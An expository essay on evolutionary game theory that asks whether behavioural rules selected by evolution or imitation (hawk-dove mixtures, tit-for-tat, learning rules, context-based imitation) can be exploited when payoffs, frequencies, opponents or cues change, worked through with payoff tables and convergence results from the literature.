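# Can a Rule Selected by Evolutionary Learning Be Exploited in a Different Environment?

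## What does it mean for evolution to select a rule, and for someone to exploit it?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviors spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. One of its founding puzzles was why the males of many snake species wrestle one another without using their fangs, when biting would seem the surer way to win. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, answered that restraint benefits the individual snake as well as the species, because an animal that always fights all-out meets retaliation, while one that retreats unhurt can compete for a mate again. Economists and philosophers later applied the same mathematics to customs and beliefs, which spread through imitation rather than reproduction.

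Models of evolutionary learning often end with the whole population following one rule. That rule beat the rivals that were present, in the contests that took place, but nobody in the model studied it and worked out how to exploit it. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it would hold up if the contests changed or if someone did try to exploit it. We need some definitions to ask that question precisely.

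### Rules and the processes that select them

A rule is a fixed mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, and the agent uses it in every situation it meets. Biologists usually use "strategy" to mean much the same thing. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) defines a strategy as a specification of what an individual will do in every situation it may face. A territorial animal's strategy therefore covers both defending its own ground and intruding on another's. A rule may also involve chance ("attack with probability one half"). In economics, the situations can differ much more. *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (Urbano Arellano and Wang, 2023) calls each situation a context, and gives the examples of an optimistic attitude that a person brings to all problems and a theoretical approach that an academic uses for all her research.

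A learning rule is one level up: it says how an agent changes its behaviour with experience. Evolution can select learning rules too. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), an evolutionary algorithm searched for a formula by which a simulated agent should adjust the weights W that it puts on its inputs. When the agent's task was to predict rewards, the search settled on

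ΔW = ηX(R − y)

where X is the input, R the reward that arrived, y the agent's own output and η the size of the step. An agent with this formula corrects its weights in proportion to its error, until they match the true values of the things it encounters. The researchers then modified the task slightly, from predicting to deciding, and the search produced a significantly different formula of the same general family. So a learning rule has a history of selection as well, and adaptability alone does not free it from that history. Whether an opponent can take advantage of an agent that keeps learning is a harder problem than the fixed case.

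Selection can work in several ways. In biology, the users of a successful rule leave more offspring, who inherit it. In social models, people copy whoever is doing better. Urbano Arellano and Wang add the realistic restriction that people compare themselves only with others who faced the same context, but then use the copied rule in every context they meet afterwards. A person can therefore copy a rule because it did well in one context, then use it in another where it does badly. Computer scientists use an evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2016) reviews simulations in which each agent carries artificial genes that determine its decisions, agents with higher payoffs reproduce more, and random mutations supply new variants. Such a population contains only a tiny fraction of all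 possible strategies at any one time, and a strategy's success depends on which others it meets.

### The replicator equation and evolutionary stability

The standard mathematical description of selection is the replicator equation. In the form that García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, use, with F written for the average, it is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses rule i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The fitness of rule i, fᵢ, is the average payoff its users currently earn, given whom they are likely to meet. F is the average fitness of the whole population, found by multiplying each rule's fitness by its share and adding the results. A rule's share grows when its fitness is above F and shrinks when it is below.

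The replicator equation can describe imitation as well as breeding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports the economist Karl Schlag's result that a population follows the equation if each person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other and copies a better performer with a probability proportional to the difference. If xᵢ is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so xᵢ stays zero. A rule that nobody uses at the start can therefore never appear. This matters for exploitation because the winning rule has never been tested against such a rule.

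The hawk-dove game illustrates the equation. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent backs down, while a dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by C. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured. Two doves share the prize. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs are as follows.

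| Payoff to the row player | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

If a share x of the population plays hawk, a hawk earns −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x, so the hawk's advantage is 1 − 2x. Hawks do better than doves when they make up less than half the population and worse when they make up more, so the population settles at half hawks. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C when C, the harm from injury, exceeds V, the value of the prize. If V exceeds C, every animal ends up playing hawk. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the mixture can take two forms, with some animals always playing hawk and the others always playing dove, or with every animal playing hawk half the time. In both forms, a randomly drawn opponent plays hawk with probability one half. We use the second form below and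 call it the half-hawk rule.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to a user of A who meets a user of B. Strategy I is an ESS if two conditions hold for every alternative J:

1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I). Against the established strategy, the newcomer does no better than the established strategy does against itself.
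2. If E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J). Where the newcomer ties, the established strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against its own kind.

Maynard Smith and Price explained why a tie needs its own condition. A newcomer that does equally well can multiply by chance until newcomers often meet each other, and how they fare in those meetings then starts to matter.

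The half-hawk rule needs this tie-breaker because every newcomer ties against it. Hawk earns (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 against it and dove earns (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so every mixture of the two also earns 0.5. If a newcomer J plays hawk with probability q, the table gives E(I, J) − E(J, J) = 2(½ − q)². This is positive whenever q differs from one half, so the half-hawk rule is an ESS.

A rule can be evolutionarily stable and still lose payoff against a particular opponent. The half-hawk rule earns −0.5 against a permanent hawk, but it counts as stable because two permanent hawks earn −1 each against each other. The tie-breaker compares the established strategy with its challenger and sets no minimum on what the rule's user earns. Stability is also relative to a list of rivals, and Maynard Smith and Parker say that one can show a strategy to be an ESS only for a specified set of alternatives. When Maynard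 Smith and Price let their simulated animals respond to each other's moves during a fight, the stable strategy was to fight gently and hit back hard if attacked, a strategy that the plain hawk-dove game does not include.

### What counts as a different environment

The selecting environment is everything about the setting that helped a rule win. It has four parts: the games (what each player can do and the resulting payoffs), how often each game comes up, the opponents, and the cues that players observe before they act. A new environment differs in at least one of these parts. Each can change while the others stay the same, so it is useful to keep them separate.

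The simplest case is a change in the games. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, a single dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury, and all-out fighting was not stable. They noted that moderate changes to the numbers would not affect this result, but a rise from 10% to 90% would, because striking first would become so valuable. The result also changes if retreating unhurt is as bad for an animal as a serious injury, as it might be in a species whose members fight once in their lives, for their only chance to breed.

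How often each context arises can matter even when every game stays the same. In the simplest version of Urbano Arellano and Wang's model, people copy anyone who does even slightly better than they do in the same context. One rule then gains on another if it does better in contexts that together arise more than half the time, however large its losses elsewhere. Suppose a rule is slightly better than its rival in a context that arises 60% of the time and disastrous in the only other context. The rule spreads, but if the two percentages later swap, its users do disastrously 60% of the time.

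Opponents are part of the environment too, and in many games the environment consists entirely of other agents, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) note in their textbook *Multiagent Systems*. A small change in the mix of opponents can change which rule evolution selects. Two of the strategies that Maynard Smith and Price simulated were nearly identical. Both fought gently and retaliated, but one also tried an occasional dangerous move and pressed on if the opponent did not hit back. Such probing helps only against meek opponents, which never fight back. By their calculation, the probing strategy takes over if meek animals make up more than 7% of the population, and the other prevails if they make up less. They add that a real population would always contain some meek animals, since the young, the old and the sick behave that way whatever their genes.

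The last part is cues. Suppose that the contestants in a hawk-dove game can tell which of them found the prize first, and that this has no bearing on who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the mixed strategy is then no longer stable, but two other rules are: "attack if you were first, otherwise retreat" and "attack if you were second, otherwise retreat". If neither animal can tell who was first, the order of arrival can't affect what they should do. So adding or removing a piece of information can decide which rule survives, without changing any payoff. A rule that relies on such information also gives anyone who can fake it a chance to exploit the rule.

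### Degraded rules and exploited rules

A rule that does badly in a new environment may be degraded or exploited. It is degraded if it does worse there without anyone gaining by tailoring their behaviour to it. It is exploited if another party gains by tailoring its behaviour to the rule, and this leaves the rule's user worse off than they would be with another available rule. The exploiter then has a reason to seek out the rule's users. Both terms apply to a rule in a particular environment, since the same rule can be safe in one and exploited in another.

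Two concepts from game theory, both defined by Shoham and Leyton-Brown, make the distinction exact. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given what the others play. Tailoring one's behaviour to a known rule means looking for a best response to it. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which is the maximum over its own strategies of its minimum payoff over everyone else's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest picturing a player who first commits to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, while the others observe it and then choose theirs to minimise that player's payoff. If a tailored opponent pushes a user below the security level, some other rule would certainly have served the user better. If the user stays above that level, anyone claiming that another rule would have been better has to name it and argue for it.

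Return now to the half-hawk rule, which evolved with V = 2 and C = 4, and let only the cost of injury change.

| | C = 4 (selecting environment) | C = 20 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hawk against its own kind | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.875 |
| Always-hawk against half-hawk | 0.5 | −3.5 | 1.25 |
| Always-dove against half-hawk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-hawk against always-hawk | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Security level | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
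| Share of hawk play that selection would now favour | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1 |

In the selecting environment, every opponent earns 0.5 against the rule, so none can gain by studying it. An opponent that always plays hawk can still reduce the user's payoff to −0.5, which is below the security level, but it also earns 0.5, so the rule is protected there by the opponent's lack of a motive.

If C rises to 20, two hawks who fight each lose 9 on average. Users of the half-hawk rule still get into such fights a quarter of the time when they meet each other, and they average −1.5 against their own kind. Always retreating would guarantee them at least 0. The rule is degraded but not exploited, because the opponents also lose 1.5 and nobody profits. An outsider who knew the rule would do best to play dove, which earns the outsider 0.5 and the user 1.5. A permanent hawk would have earned 2 from the same outsider,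 but the user still does 3 points better than against its own kind, so calling this exploitation would stretch the word.

If C is lowered to 1 instead, fights do less harm, and the rule earns more against its own kind than it did in the environment that selected it, 0.875 rather than 0.5. But an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it by always playing hawk. That opponent earns 1.25 and leaves the user 0.25, half of the 0.5 that the user could have guaranteed by always playing hawk as well. Of the two changes in this small example, only the one that looked milder produced an exploiter, which I find the most useful result.

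Exploiters can also use cues. Maynard Smith and Price observed that the best reply to a reckless fighter is to retreat at once, so animals that recognise and avoid recklessness will do well. But once many animals follow that rule, an animal can win prizes without fighting by faking uncontrollable rage. Selection should then favour animals that partly discount such displays. Their evidence was thin (the threat displays of some species do look like maniacal fury), so the argument is better taken as a plausible mechanism than as a finding. It does show how animals that send dishonest signals can exploit a rule that works well when signals are honest.

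### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on selected rules uses a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3.

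Repetition changes this, because players can respond to what happened earlier. Three strategies recur throughout the literature. Always cooperate and always defect do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability 0.9, which makes ten rounds on average. The payoffs per round, weighted by the chance that each round takes place, are then:

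| Payoff to the row player | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

The security level is 1, which a player can guarantee by always defecting. Always cooperate is exploitable because a defector earns 5 against it while its user earns 0. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round to a defector, who earns 1.4 instead of the 3 that cooperating would have brought. Always defect is hard to exploit because it never falls below the security level, but two players using it earn only a third of what two tit-for-tat players do.

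Tit-for-tat has its own weakness, which Brembs (1996) describes in a review of the field, *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. Among tit-for-tat players, always cooperate also earns 3, so its share can drift up or down by chance. The two strategies also do equally well against always cooperate, so tit-for-tat fails the second ESS condition and is not evolutionarily stable. If a share y of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, a lone defector earns 5y + 1.4(1 − y), which exceeds the residents' 3 once y passes about 44%. Drift can therefore let a defector do better than the residents without any change in the payoffs or the length of the game. García and Traulsen find the same sequence in their simulations of small populations. They call tit-for-tat's early success in computer tournaments "highly environment dependent" because it never beats an opponent head to head,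 so a tournament with different scoring could have had a different winner.

A convergence theorem, such as the one Urbano Arellano and Wang prove for imitation, identifies the rule a population will settle on, given the games, their frequencies, the rival rules and the cues. It does not establish whether someone who knows the rule can earn more at the expense of a player who uses it once one of those four has changed.

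## What do convergence results say about the selected rule?

In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that evolution should leave only learning rules that bring animals to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith took up the argument in his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. If they were right, anyone who knew a game's stable strategies could predict how evolved learners would play it without knowing how they learn.

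### The argument that evolved learners reach an ESS

Individuals can reach a stable pattern by learning. *Learning the ESS*, a chapter in Maynard Smith's book, describes an experiment with pairs of pigs in a box. A lever at one end of the box released food at the other. In the pairs that developed a steady routine, the dominant pig pressed the lever and ran to the food, while the subordinate pig waited beside the dispenser. The routine lasts because it rewards both pigs, as long as some food remains when the dominant one arrives.

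Harley also proposed a specific learning rule, the relative payoff sum. In the form given by Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, an animal keeps a score Sᵢ for each action and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its score. After every round it updates each score:

new Sᵢ = (1 − μ)Sᵢ + μrᵢ + Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the payoff just received if the animal chose action i, and zero otherwise. μ is the rate at which old payoffs fade, and rᵢ is a default level of interest in the action. Perepelitsa found that if payoffs don't fade and one action is always better, the whole population learns it. In games like hawk-dove, the population's average behaviour reaches the equilibrium mixture while individuals continue to differ. But if payoffs fade and the default levels are above zero, learners keep mixing even when one action is always better. Suppose one action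 always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, with μ = 0.1 and a default of 1 for each. The average scores then balance when the animal chooses the better action about 91% of the time. So Harley's own rule reaches the ESS only under some settings.

The general argument does not depend on that rule. O'Connor (2017), in *Evolving to Generalize*, sets it out and criticises it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

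1. Animals inherit their learning rules, and selection favours the rules whose users earn most.
2. Only the behaviour that a learning rule finally settles on matters. Payoffs earned during learning make no difference.
3. If a population's learning rule does not lead to an ESS, an individual whose rule does lead to one will earn more than the rest.
4. Sooner or later such an individual appears.

It follows that a learning rule that leads to an ESS will invade any population that lacks one, and that only such rules persist.

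ESS play does not always earn more, because an ESS can resist invasion without being able to invade. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defect is an ESS and tit-for-tat is not, yet a learner who adopts always defect among tit-for-tat players earns less than half of what they earn.

O'Connor reports Smead's (2012) objection that, by the same argument, animals born with the ESS should replace those that learn it. They do just as well and don't need the time or the larger brain that learning requires. Biologists usually reply that learning is useful when the environment varies, since an animal with fixed behaviour cannot adjust. O'Connor points out that this reply undermines the argument it was meant to defend. If the environment keeps changing, animals spend much of their lives still learning, and how well they do during that time can't be ignored.

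### Learning that trades precision for speed

O'Connor tested the point on generalisation, the habit of responding in the same way to similar situations. Biologists have documented it in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and insects. In the model, situations are arranged in a row, and a single player meets one at random each time and picks an act. Each situation has one ideal act, and the payoff falls as the chosen act gets further from it.

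The learner that does not generalise can be pictured as having an urn of coloured balls for each situation, with one colour per act. It draws a ball, performs that act, and returns the ball along with more of the same colour, in proportion to the payoff. A generalising learner also adds some balls of that colour to the urns of neighbouring situations, which makes it less accurate in the long run. With two situations and a payoff of 2 for the right act and 1 for the wrong one, a learner that passes on a tenth of each reinforcement ends up choosing correctly about five times in six. The learner that does not generalise eventually chooses the right act every time, and always choosing the right act is the game's only ESS.

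The ranking can reverse when time is short. O'Connor simulated games with 100 to 500 situations, lasting 1,000 to 1 million rounds. Strong generalisation did best when there were many situations and few rounds, unless only a near-perfect act earned much. O'Connor then let five learning rules compete under the replicator equation, one without generalisation and four with increasing amounts of it. When the population moved to a new 100-situation game every 1,000 rounds, a rule with moderate generalisation won, even though it would never reach the ESS however long a game lasted.

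O'Connor does not claim that the winner is stable, since a learner that generalised at first and discriminated later could beat it. But the result still refutes the premise that only long-run behaviour matters. Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, also found that short-term dynamics are critical. In their model, learning evolves under broader conditions when animals face a larger number of distinct challenges in a lifetime.

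O'Connor's game has no opponent, so chance alone determines how often the learner meets cases where its imprecision does harm. In one of O'Connor's examples, a bird that generalises about which berries to eat makes mistakes only near the boundary between edible and inedible ones. Such berries may be rare enough that generalising still benefits the bird. An opponent can make the boundary cases common. For instance, edible insects that resemble poisonous ones benefit when birds treat similar prey alike.

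### Is the learning rule itself stable?

Harley's argument concerns the behaviour a learning rule leads to. The rule must also do well against other learning rules, and reaching equilibrium can be a disadvantage there. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, studied rules that lead to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. He considered only uncoupled rules, which may use a player's own payoffs and the opponent's past actions but not the opponent's payoffs. Several such rules reach equilibrium in every game that has one without randomisation. Schipper then treated the choice of learning rule as a game itself, with payoffs averaged over all the games the players might face. A stable learning rule must be a best response to itself in this larger game. He proved that no uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in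 all games meets this condition.

The proof relies on the learner being unable to see its opponent's payoffs. The opponent, or "teacher", can act as if its payoffs were different, and the learner will adjust to that behaviour. The teacher can secure at least what it would earn by committing to an action first and letting the learner respond. So a learning rule that leads to equilibrium in every game gives an informed opponent a reason to manipulate it, even though this property was supposed to recommend the rule. The problem disappears for some restricted classes of games, such as those in which each player can find a good action without considering the opponent.

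Studies of particular families of learning rules also give little support to the idea that selection favours accurate learning for its own sake. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, selection leads a population to unbiased learning in one symmetric game, but mutants with a slight bias then do better than the residents. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* shows that a limited sensitivity to payoffs can evolve, especially in games with several equilibria, where it can help a player reach the equilibrium it prefers. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), learners who judge strategies only by their own immediate payoffs lose out in most of the games if learning rules evolve slowly.

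Which learning rule survives also depends on which agents play each other. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) let agents copy a neighbour's learning rule along with the neighbour's strategy. When everyone played everyone, the whole population ended up defecting, and in the case the paper works out, the two competing learning rules kept their initial shares. On a grid of 10,000 agents who played only their four nearest neighbours, some learning rules died out and others took over.

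Whether a rule counts as a learning rule or a fixed rule depends partly on how it is described. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) uses a general formula that yields Harley's rule, Bayesian learning or tit-for-tat, depending on its settings. But we can prove much more about which rule will win when the list of competing rules is fixed.

### Imitation across contexts

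Urbano Arellano and Wang provide the most complete results of this kind. In their model, people copy better performers from the same context and then use the copied rule in every context. The population is very large, and the lists of rules and contexts are finite. Context k arises with frequency πₖ, and rule i gives the result uₖ(i) in that context. In each period, every person independently draws a context and observes one randomly chosen peer who drew the same context. The imitation protocol F(u, v) is the probability that someone with result u copies a peer with result v, and it is zero unless v is larger than u.

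For each pair of rules, the number Wᵢⱼ measures how strongly imitation favours i over j:

Wᵢⱼ = Σₖ πₖ [F(uₖ(j), uₖ(i)) − F(uₖ(i), uₖ(j))]

The first term inside the brackets is the chance that a user of j switches to i when they meet in context k, and the second is the chance of the reverse. These numbers form the pairwise comparison matrix, which determines everything that happens afterwards. If xᵢ is the share of people who use rule i, its share in the next period is

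xᵢ × (1 + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

This is a version of the replicator equation with separate time steps.

Under the simplest protocol, imitate-if-better, people always copy a peer who did better, so Wᵢⱼ is the total frequency of the contexts in which rule i does better than rule j, minus the total frequency of those in which j does better. Urbano Arellano and Wang compare this to an election in which each context is a voter whose vote is weighted by the context's frequency. A rule that defeats every other rule in pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner. They prove in Theorem 1 that the population converges on a given rule from every starting point at which every rule has some users if and only if that rule is a Condorcet winner.

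A Condorcet winner takes over because its share of users keeps growing. Let x be that share and let w be the winner's narrowest margin over any rival. In each period, x grows by a factor of at least 1 + w(1 − x), so it converges to 1. A rule that loses to some rival can't take over, because that rival gains ground whenever nearly everyone uses the rule. But a Condorcet winner may not be the best rule in any context, and its average result may be the worst of all the rules.

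### When imitation never settles

There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose three contexts are equally common, and the rules rank, from best to worst, 1, 2, 3 in the first context, 2, 3, 1 in the second and 3, 1, 2 in the third. Then rule 1 defeats rule 2, rule 2 defeats rule 3, and rule 3 defeats rule 1, each in two contexts out of three. Urbano Arellano and Wang prove that the population never settles unless each rule starts with a share of exactly one third. Otherwise, each rule repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to taking over and later arbitrarily close to extinction.

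If no two rules tie, the population converges on a Condorcet winner when one exists and otherwise fails to converge from almost every starting point. Someone who observes a cycling population too briefly, or stops a simulation too early, could mistake a temporary majority for a consensus. The apparent winner is then vulnerable even if the environment stays the same, because the rule that will displace it is already in the population.

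### Frequent wins and average payoffs

Proportional imitation avoids cycles. This is the protocol that Schlag linked to the replicator equation, with F(u, v) = σ(v − u) whenever v is larger than u. The constant σ is small enough to keep every probability below one. Substituting this into the matrix gives

Wᵢⱼ = σ × (average result of i − average result of j)

where the average runs over contexts, weighted by their frequencies. Since averages are ordinary numbers, they can't form a cycle, and the rule with the highest average wins. Urbano Arellano and Wang show that only protocols of this form guarantee convergence in every environment, although the scale on which people measure results may differ between contexts.

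Suppose rule A earns 1 in a context that arises 60% of the time and −10 in the only other context, while rule B earns 0 in both.

| | Bad context 40% of the time | Bad context 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A's margin under imitate-if-better | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 |
| A's average result | 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 | 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 |
| B's average result | 0 | 0 |
| Imitate-if-better selects | A | A |
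| Proportional imitation selects | B | A |
| A's result in the bad context | −10 | −10 |

With the bad context at 40%, rule A spreads from 1% to 99% of the population in about 46 periods under imitate-if-better. The population's average result falls throughout, from almost 0 to almost −3.4, even though people only copy others who have just done better. Proportional imitation selects B instead, because people are ten times as likely to abandon A after a loss of 10 as to adopt it after a gain of 1.

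The outcome of proportional imitation depends on the scale people use to measure payoffs. If they treat any loss beyond 1 as a loss of 1, rule A appears to average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and takes over again. The outcome also depends on whom people copy. Urbano Arellano and Wang consider a variant in which people sample the whole population but copy only someone who happened to face the same context. Two people are unlikely to both face a rare context, so each context counts in proportion to the square of its frequency. In the example, if the bad context arises 20% of the time, A averages −1.2. But this variant weights A's gains by 0.64 and its losses by 0.04, and 0.64 × 1 exceeds 0.04 × 10, so A wins even under proportional imitation.

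In the right-hand column, the bad context makes up 5% of cases. A wins under both protocols and does have the higher average. Suppose an adversary who can choose the context then puts A's users in the bad one every time, so that they earn −10 where B would have earned 0. A is exploited if the adversary gains by this. The bad context could also become more common by chance, which would degrade A without exploiting it, and A would fall behind B once that context exceeded one case in eleven.

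Continued imitation would repair the damage, but A's earlier success slows the repair. Under the imitate-if-better protocol, once nearly everyone uses A, each ordinary period cuts B's share to about a tenth. When the adversary allows only the bad context, B's share can at most double each period, so each earlier ordinary period adds more than three periods to the recovery. If one person in a million still uses B when the adversary arrives, B needs 20 periods to reach half the population. In a real population, the last user of B might already be gone, and then imitation could not bring B back.

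Urbano Arellano and Wang apply their theorems to beliefs about income and show that selection can favor an extreme rule. Suppose a good state arises 60% of the time and a bad state 40%. People trade claims on the two states at fair prices and divide their wealth between the states according to their beliefs. Someone with accurate beliefs ends up with the same wealth in both states. An optimist who puts the chance of the good state at 99% ends up with 1.65 times that wealth in the good state and 2.5% of it in the bad state. The optimist does better 60% of the time, so the optimistic belief takes over under imitate-if-better. Nobody profits from this mistake at fair prices, but a trader who was the optimists' only trading partner could buy a small number of promises to pay a dollar in the bad state for a few cents each, when they are worth 40 cents on average.

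Suppose the other beliefs are drawn at random. If there are many income states, the accurate belief is very likely to win. But if the number of states is fixed and no state occurs more than half the time, then as the number of competing beliefs grows, the population almost certainly fails to settle at all, even if the accurate belief is present.

### Selection across many games

A rule that wins across many different games might be harder to exploit. In *Stochastic Evolution of Rules for Playing Normal Form Games*, Germano studied rules that prescribe a strategy for every game in a large class, with a new game drawn at random each period. He showed that the outcome depends on the "average game", in which the strategies are the rules and the payoffs are the rules' average payoffs over all the games. If one rule earns more than another in the average game whatever rules the opponents use, the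 inferior rule almost surely dies out. This can happen even to a rule that never makes an obviously bad choice in any single game.

The maxmin rule, which picks the action with the best guaranteed payoff, is one of the rules that selection eliminates in Germano's examples. It competes with a "naive" rule, which picks the action that does best if the opponent is equally likely to choose either of two actions. Suppose all payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the opponent considers only its own payoffs. The opponent's choice is then unrelated to the player's payoffs, as the naive rule assumes. The naive rule earns 0.617 on average and the maxmin rule 0.6, but the maxmin rule guarantees 0.467 on average and the naive rule 0.45. Both differences are exactly one sixtieth. Because selection responds only to the average payoff, selection over an enormous variety of games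 in this example removes the rule that offers more protection against a hostile opponent.

A rule that covers many games also has to be simple enough to use. Samuelson (2001) modelled players as simple machines that are penalized for complexity, so they may handle different games by analogy. In Mengel (2012), players learn which games to group together while learning what to do in each group. Grouping saves effort, but a player who treats two games as one must act the same way in both. The person who uses rule A in the earlier example might not distinguish the good context from the bad one. If the bad context is rare, learning to tell them apart may not be worth the effort. An opponent who can choose the game has good reason to look for such a group and pick the game in it to which the shared action is least suited.

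In *Cold play*, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2021) took selection across games further by evolving computer programs. Each program received a randomly generated two-player game, chose an action and guessed the opponent's action. No program received the same game twice. After playing random opponents, the programs entered small tournaments in which copies of high scorers replaced low scorers. The computer then altered and recombined some of the copies. There were 100 runs, each with 2,000 programs and 100,000 rounds of selection.

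In two-player games with two actions per player and more than one strict equilibrium, the programs' behaviour agreed with risk dominance, a standard criterion that selects the equilibrium where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is largest. In some other games, the programs did not play a Nash equilibrium. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé report that these departures tend to raise the programs' payoffs, which helps protect them from invasion by players who follow Nash equilibrium.

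That protection doesn't cover an opponent who tailors its play to the programs. If two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player could do better by changing its own. The traveller's dilemma, one of the games that Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé discuss, is an example. In a common version, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 2. Suppose that everyone in a population names 100 and earns 100. A Nash player who names 2 earns only 4 against them and cannot invade. A player who knows that they name 100 can name 99, which earns it 101 and leaves its opponent with 97.

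Selection might produce that player if the traveller's dilemma came up often. But when every game is new and drawn from a vast range, a program that exploits the others in one unusual kind of game rarely gets to use its advantage, so selection puts little pressure on the others to correct the weakness. An outsider who can choose the game doesn't have to wait for that kind to come up.

### What the theorems hold fixed

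The convergence results in this literature depend on keeping several things constant:

- The payoffs in each context or game stay the same. Urbano Arellano and Wang allow results to vary by chance, but the chances themselves don't change.
- The frequencies stay the same too. Germano's games differ from period to period, but they always come from one distribution, and no player influences the draw.
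- The list of competing rules is complete from the start. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's simulations do create new programs, though only in a set format and by random changes to old ones.
- The opponents are other members of the population, who follow one of the competing rules, so some of the winner's behaviour may never be put to the test.
- People recognise the contexts in the same way and keep the same method of comparing results. A change in either can select a different rule while every payoff stays as it was.
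- For Urbano Arellano and Wang, the population is infinite. In a finite one, imitation eventually stops changing anything, but this may happen only because of an extremely rare accident, such as everyone meeting the same context at once.

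## What does selection leave untested?

A rule can contain instructions that its users never carry out. Tit-for-tat includes the instruction to answer a defection with a defection, but when everyone uses tit-for-tat, nobody defects, so the instruction never affects anyone's payoff. Selection works only through payoffs, so a player who lost the instruction would do as well as the rest, and the loss could spread by chance.

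An instruction that users follow every day can also fail. Animals respond to cues, such as colour or reflected light, that accompanied water or a mate while the response was evolving. Selection can keep such a response accurate for thousands of generations, but the response will still fail when something new produces the same cue.

### Situations that never arise

In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, a rule that reacts to the opponent's past moves needs one response for the first round, two for the second (one for each move the opponent may have made), four for the third and so on up to 512 for the tenth, or 1,023 in total. If both players always cooperate, each player's rule uses only ten of these responses. The other 1,013 can change in any way without affecting either player's score.

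In the first section's version of the game, which lasts ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat and always cooperate both score an average of 30 points against a tit-for-tat player. Biologists call a newcomer that ties like this a neutral mutant, because selection neither favours nor opposes it, and call the random change in its numbers neutral drift. Most neutral mutants soon die out. The chance that one ever has k descendants alive at the same time is about 1 in k, so in a population of 100, always cooperate grows from one user to 45 about once in every 45 times it appears. In a larger population, it needs more users to reach the same share, but more mutants also appear, so it reaches that share about as often.

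As the first section showed, a lone defector does better than everyone else once unconditional cooperators pass 4/9 of the population. But a defector who can invade at that point can't necessarily take over. Defectors do most harm to the unconditional cooperators, who earn 9 points less than tit-for-tat players in every meeting with a defector. The defectors' victims therefore become scarcer as the defectors multiply. The replicator equation has an exact solution here. Let u be the number of unconditional cooperators per tit-for-tat player and v the number of defectors per tit-for-tat player. Then

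v = 16 − 2u + K/u^(1/9)

where the starting point determines the constant K. If the defectors start out rare, K is negative when u begins below 8, and they eventually die out. If u begins above 8, K is positive and they take over. A ratio of 8 means that always cooperate has 8/9 of the population. Between 4/9 and 8/9, the defectors flourish for a while and then starve. Starting from 70% unconditional cooperators, they climb to about half the population and vanish, leaving always cooperate with about 11% and tit-for-tat with the rest. In a small population, of course, bad luck during such an episode could finish off the tit-for-tat players.

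Both thresholds assume a defector who defects blindly. A player who tests each opponent first can profit with far fewer unconditional cooperators in the population. Suppose it defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the other player retaliates in the second round, it cooperates from then on. If not, it defects for the rest of the game. Against tit-for-tat this earns 29.3 points, 0.7 fewer than cooperating throughout. Against always cooperate it earns 48.2. Testing therefore does better than cooperating throughout once unconditional cooperators make up about 4% of the population, less than a tenth of the share that the blind defector needs. Someone watching the population would see everyone cooperating in every round and couldn't tell whether that share was 4% or 90%.

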